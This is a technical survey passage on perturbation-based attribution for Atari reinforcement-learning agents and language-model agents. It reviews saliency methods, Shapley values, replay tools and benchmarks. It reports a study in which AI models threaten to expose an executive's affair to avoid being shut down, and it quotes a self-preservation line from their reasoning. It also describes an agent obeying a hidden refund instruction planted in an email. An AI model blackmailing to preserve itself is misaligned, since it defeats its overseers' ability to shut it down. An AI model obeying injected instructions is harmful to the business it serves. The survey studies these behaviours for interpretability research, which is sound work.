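where $1-m_c$ is highest at $c$ and falls off along a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Let $\ell$ be the list of logits for all the actions. The saliency of the region for the policy and for the state value is then

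$$S_\pi(c) = \tfrac12\big\|\ell(I_{1:t}) - \ell(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2, \qquad S_V(c) = \tfrac12\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2.$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame altered. The method repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 positions on an 80 by 80 pixel frame. Because the differences are squared, the map doesn't show whether a region supports or opposes the agent's choice.

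Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as uncertainty about where an object is, but this is doubtful for very small objects. Suppose a white ball fills one pixel on a black background, and the mask fully replaces the original frame with the blurred one at the mask's centre. Their blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, so if the mask is centred on the ball, the ball's pixel keeps about 2% of its brightness and the ball practically disappears. If the mask is centred 5 pixels away, the pixel keeps about 40%. Ordinary frames never show a dim ball, so an agent trained on them has had no reason to learn that dimness means uncertainty.

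The maps can still suggest things that are hard to notice by watching the agent play. In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against this predictable opponent. But the network has a memory of earlier frames, which the method leaves intact. If that memory already supplies the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball in one frame removes little information, and an agent that follows the ball closely could produce the same map. Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would help distinguish the two explanations.

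They also planted a shortcut, much like the noise patch in the X-ray experiment. They added pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the action a strong agent would most probably take, and trained agents to rely on these hints. They report that saliency maps helped non-experts recognise when an agent was earning its rewards for the wrong reasons.

### Black patches and missing paddles

In most Atari games, unlike in photographs, a black patch can delete an object because the background is close to black. In Space Invaders, a frame with one alien blacked out may look exactly like a frame after the player has shot that alien. But blacking out a Pong paddle produces a screen that never occurs during play, because both paddles are always present.

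Even a plausible deletion changes the state, not just the information about it. An agent that no longer receives the pixels of a dangerous enemy may give every action a higher value, which would be correct if the enemy were gone. An off-distribution frame can also arbitrarily raise or lower all the action values at once. In both cases, a large change in $V$ or $Q$ does little to explain why the agent moved left instead of right.

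### Isolating the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, illustrate this with a chess position in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so methods that measure the change in $V$ or $Q$ highlight the queen. Their method, SARFA, measures how far the chosen action $\hat a$ falls relative to the others. It first converts the action values into shares:

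$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a),$$

where $s'$ is the altered state. It then leaves out the chosen action, calculates the shares of the remaining ones before and after the change, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between them. The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a measure of similarity $K$:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

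A feature therefore scores highly only if removing it weakens the agent's preference for the chosen action and leaves its relative preferences among the other actions mostly unchanged. The table shows this for an invented agent whose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0. The agent chooses the action with value 2.

| Effect of removing a feature | Fall in the chosen action's value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
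|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three values fall by 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action falls, by 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Only the second action rises, by 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

SARFA cancels a shift that affects the values of all actions equally, whatever its cause, so it removes one kind of artefact without changing the baseline. When only the chosen action's value falls, SARFA does not show whether the agent lost information or reacted to the replacement input.

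The score in the last row is nearly as high as in the row above, which is a weakness because Puri and colleagues want a low score for a feature whose removal merely makes another action more attractive. The penalty can be stronger in chess, where there are more alternatives. If one of 30 equally good alternatives becomes far better than the rest, $K$ falls to about 0.23. The scores also depend on the units of reward. Counting rewards in units ten times larger would lower the score of 0.62 to 0.09 without changing how the agent plays.

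Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps are useful by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, 72.41% with a SARFA map and 40.84% with a map from the method of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA was also better at picking out the pieces that three strong players had marked as important in 100 other puzzles. Both tests measure how plausible the maps are, not how faithfully they describe the agent.

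The results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Most of the chess results concern Stockfish 10, which searches through possible moves and evaluates positions with heuristics. It has no training distribution in the sense that a neural network does. The researchers also never removed a king, because the resulting position would be illegal. For Atari, they used the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues, and they acknowledge that some altered states may be invalid, such as Pong without a paddle.

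### Measurements on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) provide the most direct evidence on replacements in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained deep Q-networks, which output a value for each possible action, on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. They compared occlusion, LIME, RISE, SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues on 1,000 states from each game.

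One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that depends on what the agent has learned should change a great deal. The blur method's maps changed surprisingly little when the output layer was randomised, so Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Measuring only the chosen action, instead of the logits of all actions, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights, so the cause was how the method scored the change, not the blur.

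Passing the randomisation test doesn't rule out artefacts caused by the blur. An agent's reaction to a strange patch also depends on its weights, so a map full of such reactions could pass the test.

The other test, insertion, restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. Huber and colleagues ran it with black and with random colours as baselines. They measured both the advantage of the chosen action and its action value divided by the value on the original frame, which they treat as a measure of the state value. The table gives the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man; higher is better.

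| Saliency map | Output measured | Test with black | Test with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | Action value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey | Action value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Action value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the occlusion colour from black to grey moved occlusion's score from far above the random map's to below it on one test, and did the opposite on the other. People often use blur to avoid depending on a colour, but it did well only on the test with random colours. Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that worked on both tests, yet no method did well throughout. On the test with random colours, the random maps slightly outscored all the methods in the main comparison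 for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

With black, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, and LIME was best in Breakout. Occlusion was generally strong for the action value. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good guide to how the game is going but may not matter for the next move, so both kinds of map could be right. In describing SARFA, the paper's appendix uses the divergence $D$ itself as $K$. If the program did the same, an effect on the chosen action alone would score zero, and the SARFA results would not apply to the method that Puri and colleagues described.

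Some agents made errors on completely replaced frames, which are off-distribution inputs. Some gave these frames large negative action values, even though no state's true value can be below zero, because the reward was the change in the game's score and the score never falls in these four games. At other times, an agent valued a completely replaced frame above the original.

The average of 3.08 for occlusion also looks odd. Every action-value curve ends at 1, when the frame is fully restored. If the area is calculated over the fraction of pixels restored, as is usual, then the partly restored frames had about three times the action value of the originals on average. Some of them may have been better states, with Pac-Man in place and the ghosts still missing. Others may have triggered an error, or had an original value so small that the ratio became very large. All of these raise the insertion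 score, but none of them shows that the map identified the agent's reasons.

All of this concerns frames with many or all of their pixels replaced. That blurring one sprite distorts the output in a similar way is an inference, supported mainly by the experiments on image classifiers. Testing it would require comparing the agent's output on a frame with a blurred alien to its output on the same frame after the game itself had removed the alien.

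### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the positions of objects, the score and other parts of the game state. The game then draws the screen as usual. They argue that blurring or masking produces images that the game could not have drawn.

Atrey and colleagues' immediate concern was how people use saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that made claims about agents based on saliency maps, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three such explanations on agents they had trained.

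The first was that a Breakout agent learns to aim at tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a ball that gets through a tunnel in the wall can destroy many bricks from above. The tunnel was highly salient in one frame. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended heavily on location, which counts against a general concept of a tunnel, although the experiment did not measure where the agent aimed.

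In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: they held it fixed, reset it to zero every few steps, changed it to random numbers, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent earned different amounts of reward in each case, usually because it died early, so it did use the score. But the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The maps correctly marked the score as important but gave almost no indication of when a change to it would ruin the agent's play.

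The last explanation was that the Amidar agent detects enemies when they come close. Moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

These edits are better replacements than a blurred patch because the game draws every frame correctly, but a frame can still show a state that never occurs in play. Shifted bricks can form a wall that might occur in some game, whereas a score that counts down from 3,000 cannot occur in Amidar. The agent may therefore have lost some of its reward because the score was unfamiliar. The saliency maps for the edited states also came from methods such as blurring and masking, whose artefacts may have contributed to the odd patterns.

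The same tool could directly measure an artefact of blurring. A researcher could delete one alien from the game's memory, have the game redraw the screen, and check that similar frames occur in recorded play. The difference between the agent's outputs on this frame and on the blurred one would show how much the blur itself contributed.

### Replacements from states the agent visits

Conditional replacement extends this idea to any set of features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier researchers had simply applied the SHAP software to an agent's policy or state value. This amounts to marginal replacement. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), by the same researchers, explains that a fixed placeholder is no better unless the agent saw it in training.

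They instead average the policy over the states that the agent visits. If $C$ is the set of known features and $s_C$ are their values, the probability of action $a$ becomes

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s'),$$

where $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following its policy is in state $s'$, given those values. Of all the policies that use only the features in $C$, this one stays closest to the original on average, as measured by the squared difference in action probabilities.

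Even with realistic replacements, an attribution depends on which output is being explained. Beechey and colleagues describe a small grid in which every move deducts 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10. The best move is always north. The agent earns a total of 8 points from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. If its position is unknown, the expected total is 8.5, and learning that it is in the lower row reduces this to 8. The row therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5 when the output explained is the action value. But the agent would go north from either row, so knowing the row changes neither its choice nor the reward it actually earns.

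An agent's own behaviour determines which features occur together, a further complication that classifiers do not have. Suppose a Breakout agent reads only the ball's position and always keeps its paddle directly below the ball. The ball's position can then be inferred from the paddle's, so conditional Shapley values split the credit between them. If the agent were clumsier and its paddle less predictable, the ball would get more of the credit.

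The main obstacle to using these values is the amount of computation they require, because an exact calculation covers every subset of features and every state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict $\pi_C$ from partly masked states and another to predict the Shapley values. The first network receives placeholders, but it was trained on them, and the policy itself never receives any. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error was below 0.01. On the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training still converged, but nobody could calculate the exact values to check the result.

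A typical Atari agent receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Beechey and Şimşek say that in such large state spaces, recorded play covers the possible states too thinly to estimate which ones occur, and they suggest learning a model of the states. A learned model would raise the same questions that generative models raised for photographs.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) makes the problem smaller by compressing the frames into 16 learned features and attributing the agent's actions to those, using Shapley values defined with conditional replacement. However, a learned feature's score does not directly show which object on the screen mattered. One Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action in every recorded state, so its scores were practically zero. An agent that ignores the screen should get such scores, but blurring the screen could still change this agent's logits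 and produce a colourful map.

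## Language-model agents

A language-model agent works in steps, as a game-playing agent does, but its input is text. At each step the model reads a history of instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier reasoning. It then writes a message or calls a tool, such as a database search or a refund system. To explain one decision, a developer can treat each item in the history as a feature, remove it and measure how much the decision changes. Research on this is recent, and the main results come from preprints that have not passed peer review.

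### Deleting a message

Suppose three agents work on a maths problem. A Reasoner writes a plan, an Actor writes a solution, and a Verifier checks it and gives the answer. To find out what the plan contributed, a researcher can replace it with a null message, either empty or a fixed placeholder, and let the other two finish. If the answer is now wrong, the plan may have been useful, or the Actor may have reacted badly to a history without one.

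Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, an unreviewed preprint first posted in March 2026, calculate how much this replacement changes what later agents read. Let $\pi(\varnothing \mid h)$ be the probability that the agent, after reading the history $h$, would have sent the null message itself. Let $P$ be the distribution of what a later agent reads in ordinary runs, and $P_\varnothing$ the distribution after the replacement. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their Proposition 1 implies that, when the later agent reads the message word for word,

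$$\mathrm{TV}(P, P_\varnothing) \ge 1 - \pi(\varnothing \mid h).$$

Suppose the Reasoner sends an empty plan with probability 0.02 in ordinary runs, so the Actor reads a non-empty plan with probability 0.98. Replacing every plan with an empty one lowers that probability to zero. The shift is therefore at least 0.98, and running the experiment more often does not reduce it.

The proposition requires that the agent have some chance of sending a message other than the null one, and that the system paste earlier messages into later prompts so that a reader could recover the exact message from the prompt. If a later agent reads only a summary, different messages may produce the same text. The bound then includes only messages that could never lead to the same text as the null message, and it can fall to zero.

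The same proof works for any fixed message, so a large shift does not show that the replacement is strange. If the researcher inserts an ordinary plan that the Reasoner writes 2% of the time, the shift is still at least 0.98. The proposition shows that ablation compares the agent's usual range of messages with one particular message, but it does not show whether the later agents treat that message as abnormal.

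### How much the result changes

The shift also says little about how much the team's performance changes. If $V(o)$ is the expected reward after a later agent reads $o$, the change $B$ in the average reward satisfies

$$|B| \le (\max V - \min V)\,\mathrm{TV}(P, P_\varnothing).$$

Suppose the team solves 80% of problems after a real plan and 75% after an empty one. With the Reasoner present, it solves $0.98 \times 80 + 0.02 \times 75 = 79.9\%$ on average. Ablating the Reasoner lowers this by only 4.9 points, to 75%, even though the shift is 0.98.

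*The Trace Is the State* calls this difference a bias because it measures the value of having a Reasoner at all, not the value of the plan the Reasoner wrote. It is the right number for a developer deciding whether to drop the Reasoner. The bias adds the same amount to the score of every plan the Reasoner could have written, so it does not change how those plans rank. But the amount differs between steps, so it can change which of two agents seems to have contributed more.

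The researchers measured the effect of the Reasoner's plan by removing it on 150 questions from MATH500, a set of maths problems. Replacing the plan with an empty message or with a placeholder gave results that did not detectably differ from each other, though the two baselines are similar. In 52 of the 150 cases, the plan had an above-median influence on the final answer and the sampled plans had different success rates. The average effect in these cases was only 0.02, and the middle half of the effects ranged from −0.08 to 0.19. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, was 0.20. Part of that must be noise, because each success rate with a plan came from only 16 runs. The Actor also reads the original question, which may explain why an empty plan did so little harm on average.

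### Redrawing a step

A researcher can have the agent generate a step again from the same history, instead of blanking it, and then let the run continue. The new step is one the agent could have produced. This is conditional replacement, except that the later items do not stay fixed, because the agent also generates them again in response to the new step.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, an unreviewed preprint from June 2026, builds a debugging tool on this idea. The tool records the exact history $s_k$ before each step $k$ and the action $a_k$, which the model draws from its policy $\pi(a \mid s_k)$. It offers five interventions:

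- redraw the action from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace a tool result
- edit the history
- switch to another model from that step on

After an intervention, the agent runs to the end many times, and a scoring function chosen by the user rates each outcome between 0 and 1. Because the model's output is partly random, the result is a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval.

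Redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it, which makes the effects hard to interpret. Suppose a customer-support agent wrongly issued a refund, that it chooses the refund 40% of the time when it repeats that decision, and that the other steps have no influence of their own.

| Step the tool redraws | Wrong refunds afterwards | Fall from the observed run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 40% | 60 points |
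| Deciding on the refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order seems as important as the decision only because the agent then decides again. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, under which the tool selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, that step is the decision.

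The step that the rule names can depend on the number of runs. If redrawing the "issuing" step prevented the refund 2% of the time, 20 runs would usually show no effect, and the rule would still name the decision. With 1,000 runs, the interval would exclude zero, and the rule would name the issuing step, although the decision matters far more. A developer should therefore look at the size of every step's effect as well as the step the rule names.

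The rule also fails when two steps jointly cause a bad outcome. Shah tested the tool on small artificial models with known causes, including one in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. If both went wrong in the observed run, redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one and lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 0.3. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.70, sum to 1.61, well above the total effect of 0.91, and the rule identifies only the later step.

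For such cases the tool also estimates Shapley values, keeping some steps unchanged and redrawing the others. It gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, where the exact value for each is 0.455, and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. In another artificial model with three steps, the point-of-commitment rule correctly picked the middle one. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and known, but they don't show that the tool finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

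To isolate a step's direct effect, one could use the same random numbers in the original and altered runs, but Shah notes that this is hard once the histories diverge. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows one reason. In a text game, an agent that meets a bear picks option 2, which means hiding. When a lion appears instead, option 2 means facing it. Reusing the random numbers behind each token makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although its first choice was cautious. The paper's method carries over the meaning of the choice, such as caution, instead of its wording.

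### How reliable redrawn scores are

*The Trace Is the State* applies redrawing to teams of agents. Its method, C3, samples several messages for one step, lets the team finish the task several times after each, and compares the average rewards. The researchers ranked four alternative messages using four runs each, then compared this ranking with one from 16 new runs per message. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two independent 16-run rankings. A neural network trained to predict the rewards reached only 0.29.

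Those results come from a team of two agents. The researchers also tested longer chains, scoring the opening message twice with half of the runs each time. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent chain but 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, where the opening agent only restates the problem. Its possible messages hardly differ in value, so a ranking from a few runs is almost entirely noise. Repeating the ranking with new runs takes little compute and can detect this.

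### Resampled and handwritten reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers often test how that reasoning influences the action by inserting a sentence of their own. In *Thought Branches*, an unreviewed preprint, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared such edits with sentences resampled from the model. In their main scenario, an AI assistant at a company learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some models threaten to expose him. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and continued each run 100 times from every sentence of its reasoning.

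They then inserted sentences that might deter the model, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different run. For the resampled version, they sampled many next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. The table shows how the nearby reasoning changed in blackmail runs and in a second scenario about whistleblowing.

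| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail runs, resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones, but the models were much less likely to ignore the resampled ones. The difference was larger in the final decision, where some kinds of resampled sentence reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%, while inserted sentences from the other three sources had effects near zero.

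Grey patches usually make a feature seem more important than it is, but here the unfamiliar replacement seems to hide an effect, because the model carries on as if the sentence were not there. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers matched meanings by a numerical measure of similarity, and a resampled expression of doubt may have been stronger or more specific than the handwritten one.

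The model may also write a removed sentence again later in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled the reasoning repeatedly until similar content stopped appearing. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the final decision (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

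The effect of plans may come partly from how the researchers selected the runs. They kept only those in which similar content never returned, and a run that never mentions exposing the affair is unlikely to end in a threat to expose it. This selection would tend to raise scores, so it does not explain the low score for self-preservation. Macar and colleagues warn that what a model writes may not match its internal processing, and note that they tested specific prompts.

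They also show why deleting an item from a finished history can miss its influence. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted its opening sentences under the same question with the hint removed. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Deleting only the hint would therefore leave much of its influence in the reasoning.

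### Predicting real interventions

Redrawing or editing every item takes many runs, so some systems predict the effect instead. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from August, describes one such system for an agent that answers business questions at a large e-commerce company. The agent's history can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the system compresses the tool results. If compression removes something the agent needs, the agent has to call the tool again. A neural network predicts how much extra work, in repeated calls and tokens, results from compressing each tool result instead of keeping it in full.

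To check the predictions, Lin and colleagues restarted the agent from saved states. They ran it once with the chosen compression and once with a single tool result restored in full, and repeated both runs with three random seeds. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.66. The network predicted the direction of the effect correctly 84% of the time, and its top three tool results overlapped with the measured top three by 82%.

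These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate. A typical task has five to ten tool calls, so choosing three results at random would give an overlap of 30% to 60% on average. If most of the effects have the same sign, always guessing that sign would also do well on direction. However, three pairs of runs give a noisy measurement, which limits how high the correlation can be. The test restores information instead of deleting it and measures cost instead of the agent's choice of action, so it does not show that attributions from deleted messages predict what an agent would do.

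### Benchmarks with labelled causes

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026), another unreviewed preprint, provides 1,351 agent histories, each labelled with the main cause of the agent's final behaviour. That behaviour is a step in the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal. Language models helped write and check the labels, and the researchers also report human review.

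They tested two simple attribution methods. One adds the items in order and measures how much each raises the log probability of the behaviour. The other deletes one item from the full history and measures how much the log probability falls. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Behaviour | Adding items | Deleting an item | Deleting, cause just before the behaviour | Deleting, cause further back |
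|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the task | 62.1% | 37.2% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% | 94.6% | 44.6% |

The researchers write that steps in the task were consistently the easiest to attribute, but they were the hardest to attribute with deletion. The perfect score for nearby causes means little because the history usually contained only two items, the system's instructions and the user's request.

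The 12% for more distant causes may reflect repetition in the history, as in the earlier example of the train's departure time. If an agent has already opened a bill and checked the account balance, deleting the user's request to pay it hardly lowers the probability of a payment. The deletion score may accurately measure how little the model depends on the request at that point, even though the request is correctly labeled as the reason for the whole run.

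The labels in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* come from reading the agents' histories, without rerunning the agents to test whether changing the labelled item changes their behaviour. The paper therefore measures agreement with a judgement about root causes, not faithfulness. It acknowledges that some histories have more than one reasonable explanation.

### Inputs the agent did not choose

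Redrawing a step measures how much the outcome depends on a choice that could have gone differently, but it cannot measure the effect of a fixed input. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and the agent obeys it 98% of the time. After a wrong refund, redrawing the decision lowers the probability of a refund only from 100% to 98%, so the decision seems unimportant and the email's influence is missed. Removing the instruction lowers the probability to 2%.

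The agent's policy doesn't generate the customer's email, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. An empty email is unusual and may make the agent ask for more information. An email from another customer changes the request as well as the hidden instruction. Deleting only the suspicious sentence leaves an ordinary email and isolates that sentence's effect, but the researcher has to suspect the sentence already.

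### Actions that cannot be undone

Rerunning an agent also requires restoring everything that affects what happens next. *The Trace Is the State* treats a rerun as exact if the record contains every such influence, including tool results and stored memories. The system can redraw random influences, which adds noise but no bias. The guarantee does not apply if the system can neither restore an influence from the record nor redraw it.

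*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, an unreviewed survey by Liu and Li (2026), ranks reruns as the strongest evidence about an item's contribution but notes the same limit. Replaying the text alone cannot restore a deleted file, reverse a payment or return a changing website to its earlier state. Some of these cases need a saved copy of the whole environment. The model may also respond differently to an identical history, because hosted services can vary even at their least random setting. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replayed agent repeats its original actions.

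A developer can rerun the agent with simulated versions of tools that have lasting effects, as Shah did. But if a simulated payment system replies too quickly or in an unusual format, its reply is itself an unfamiliar input. Before replacing any part of the history, the developer can run the agent on the unchanged history with the simulated tools and check that it behaves as it did with the real ones.
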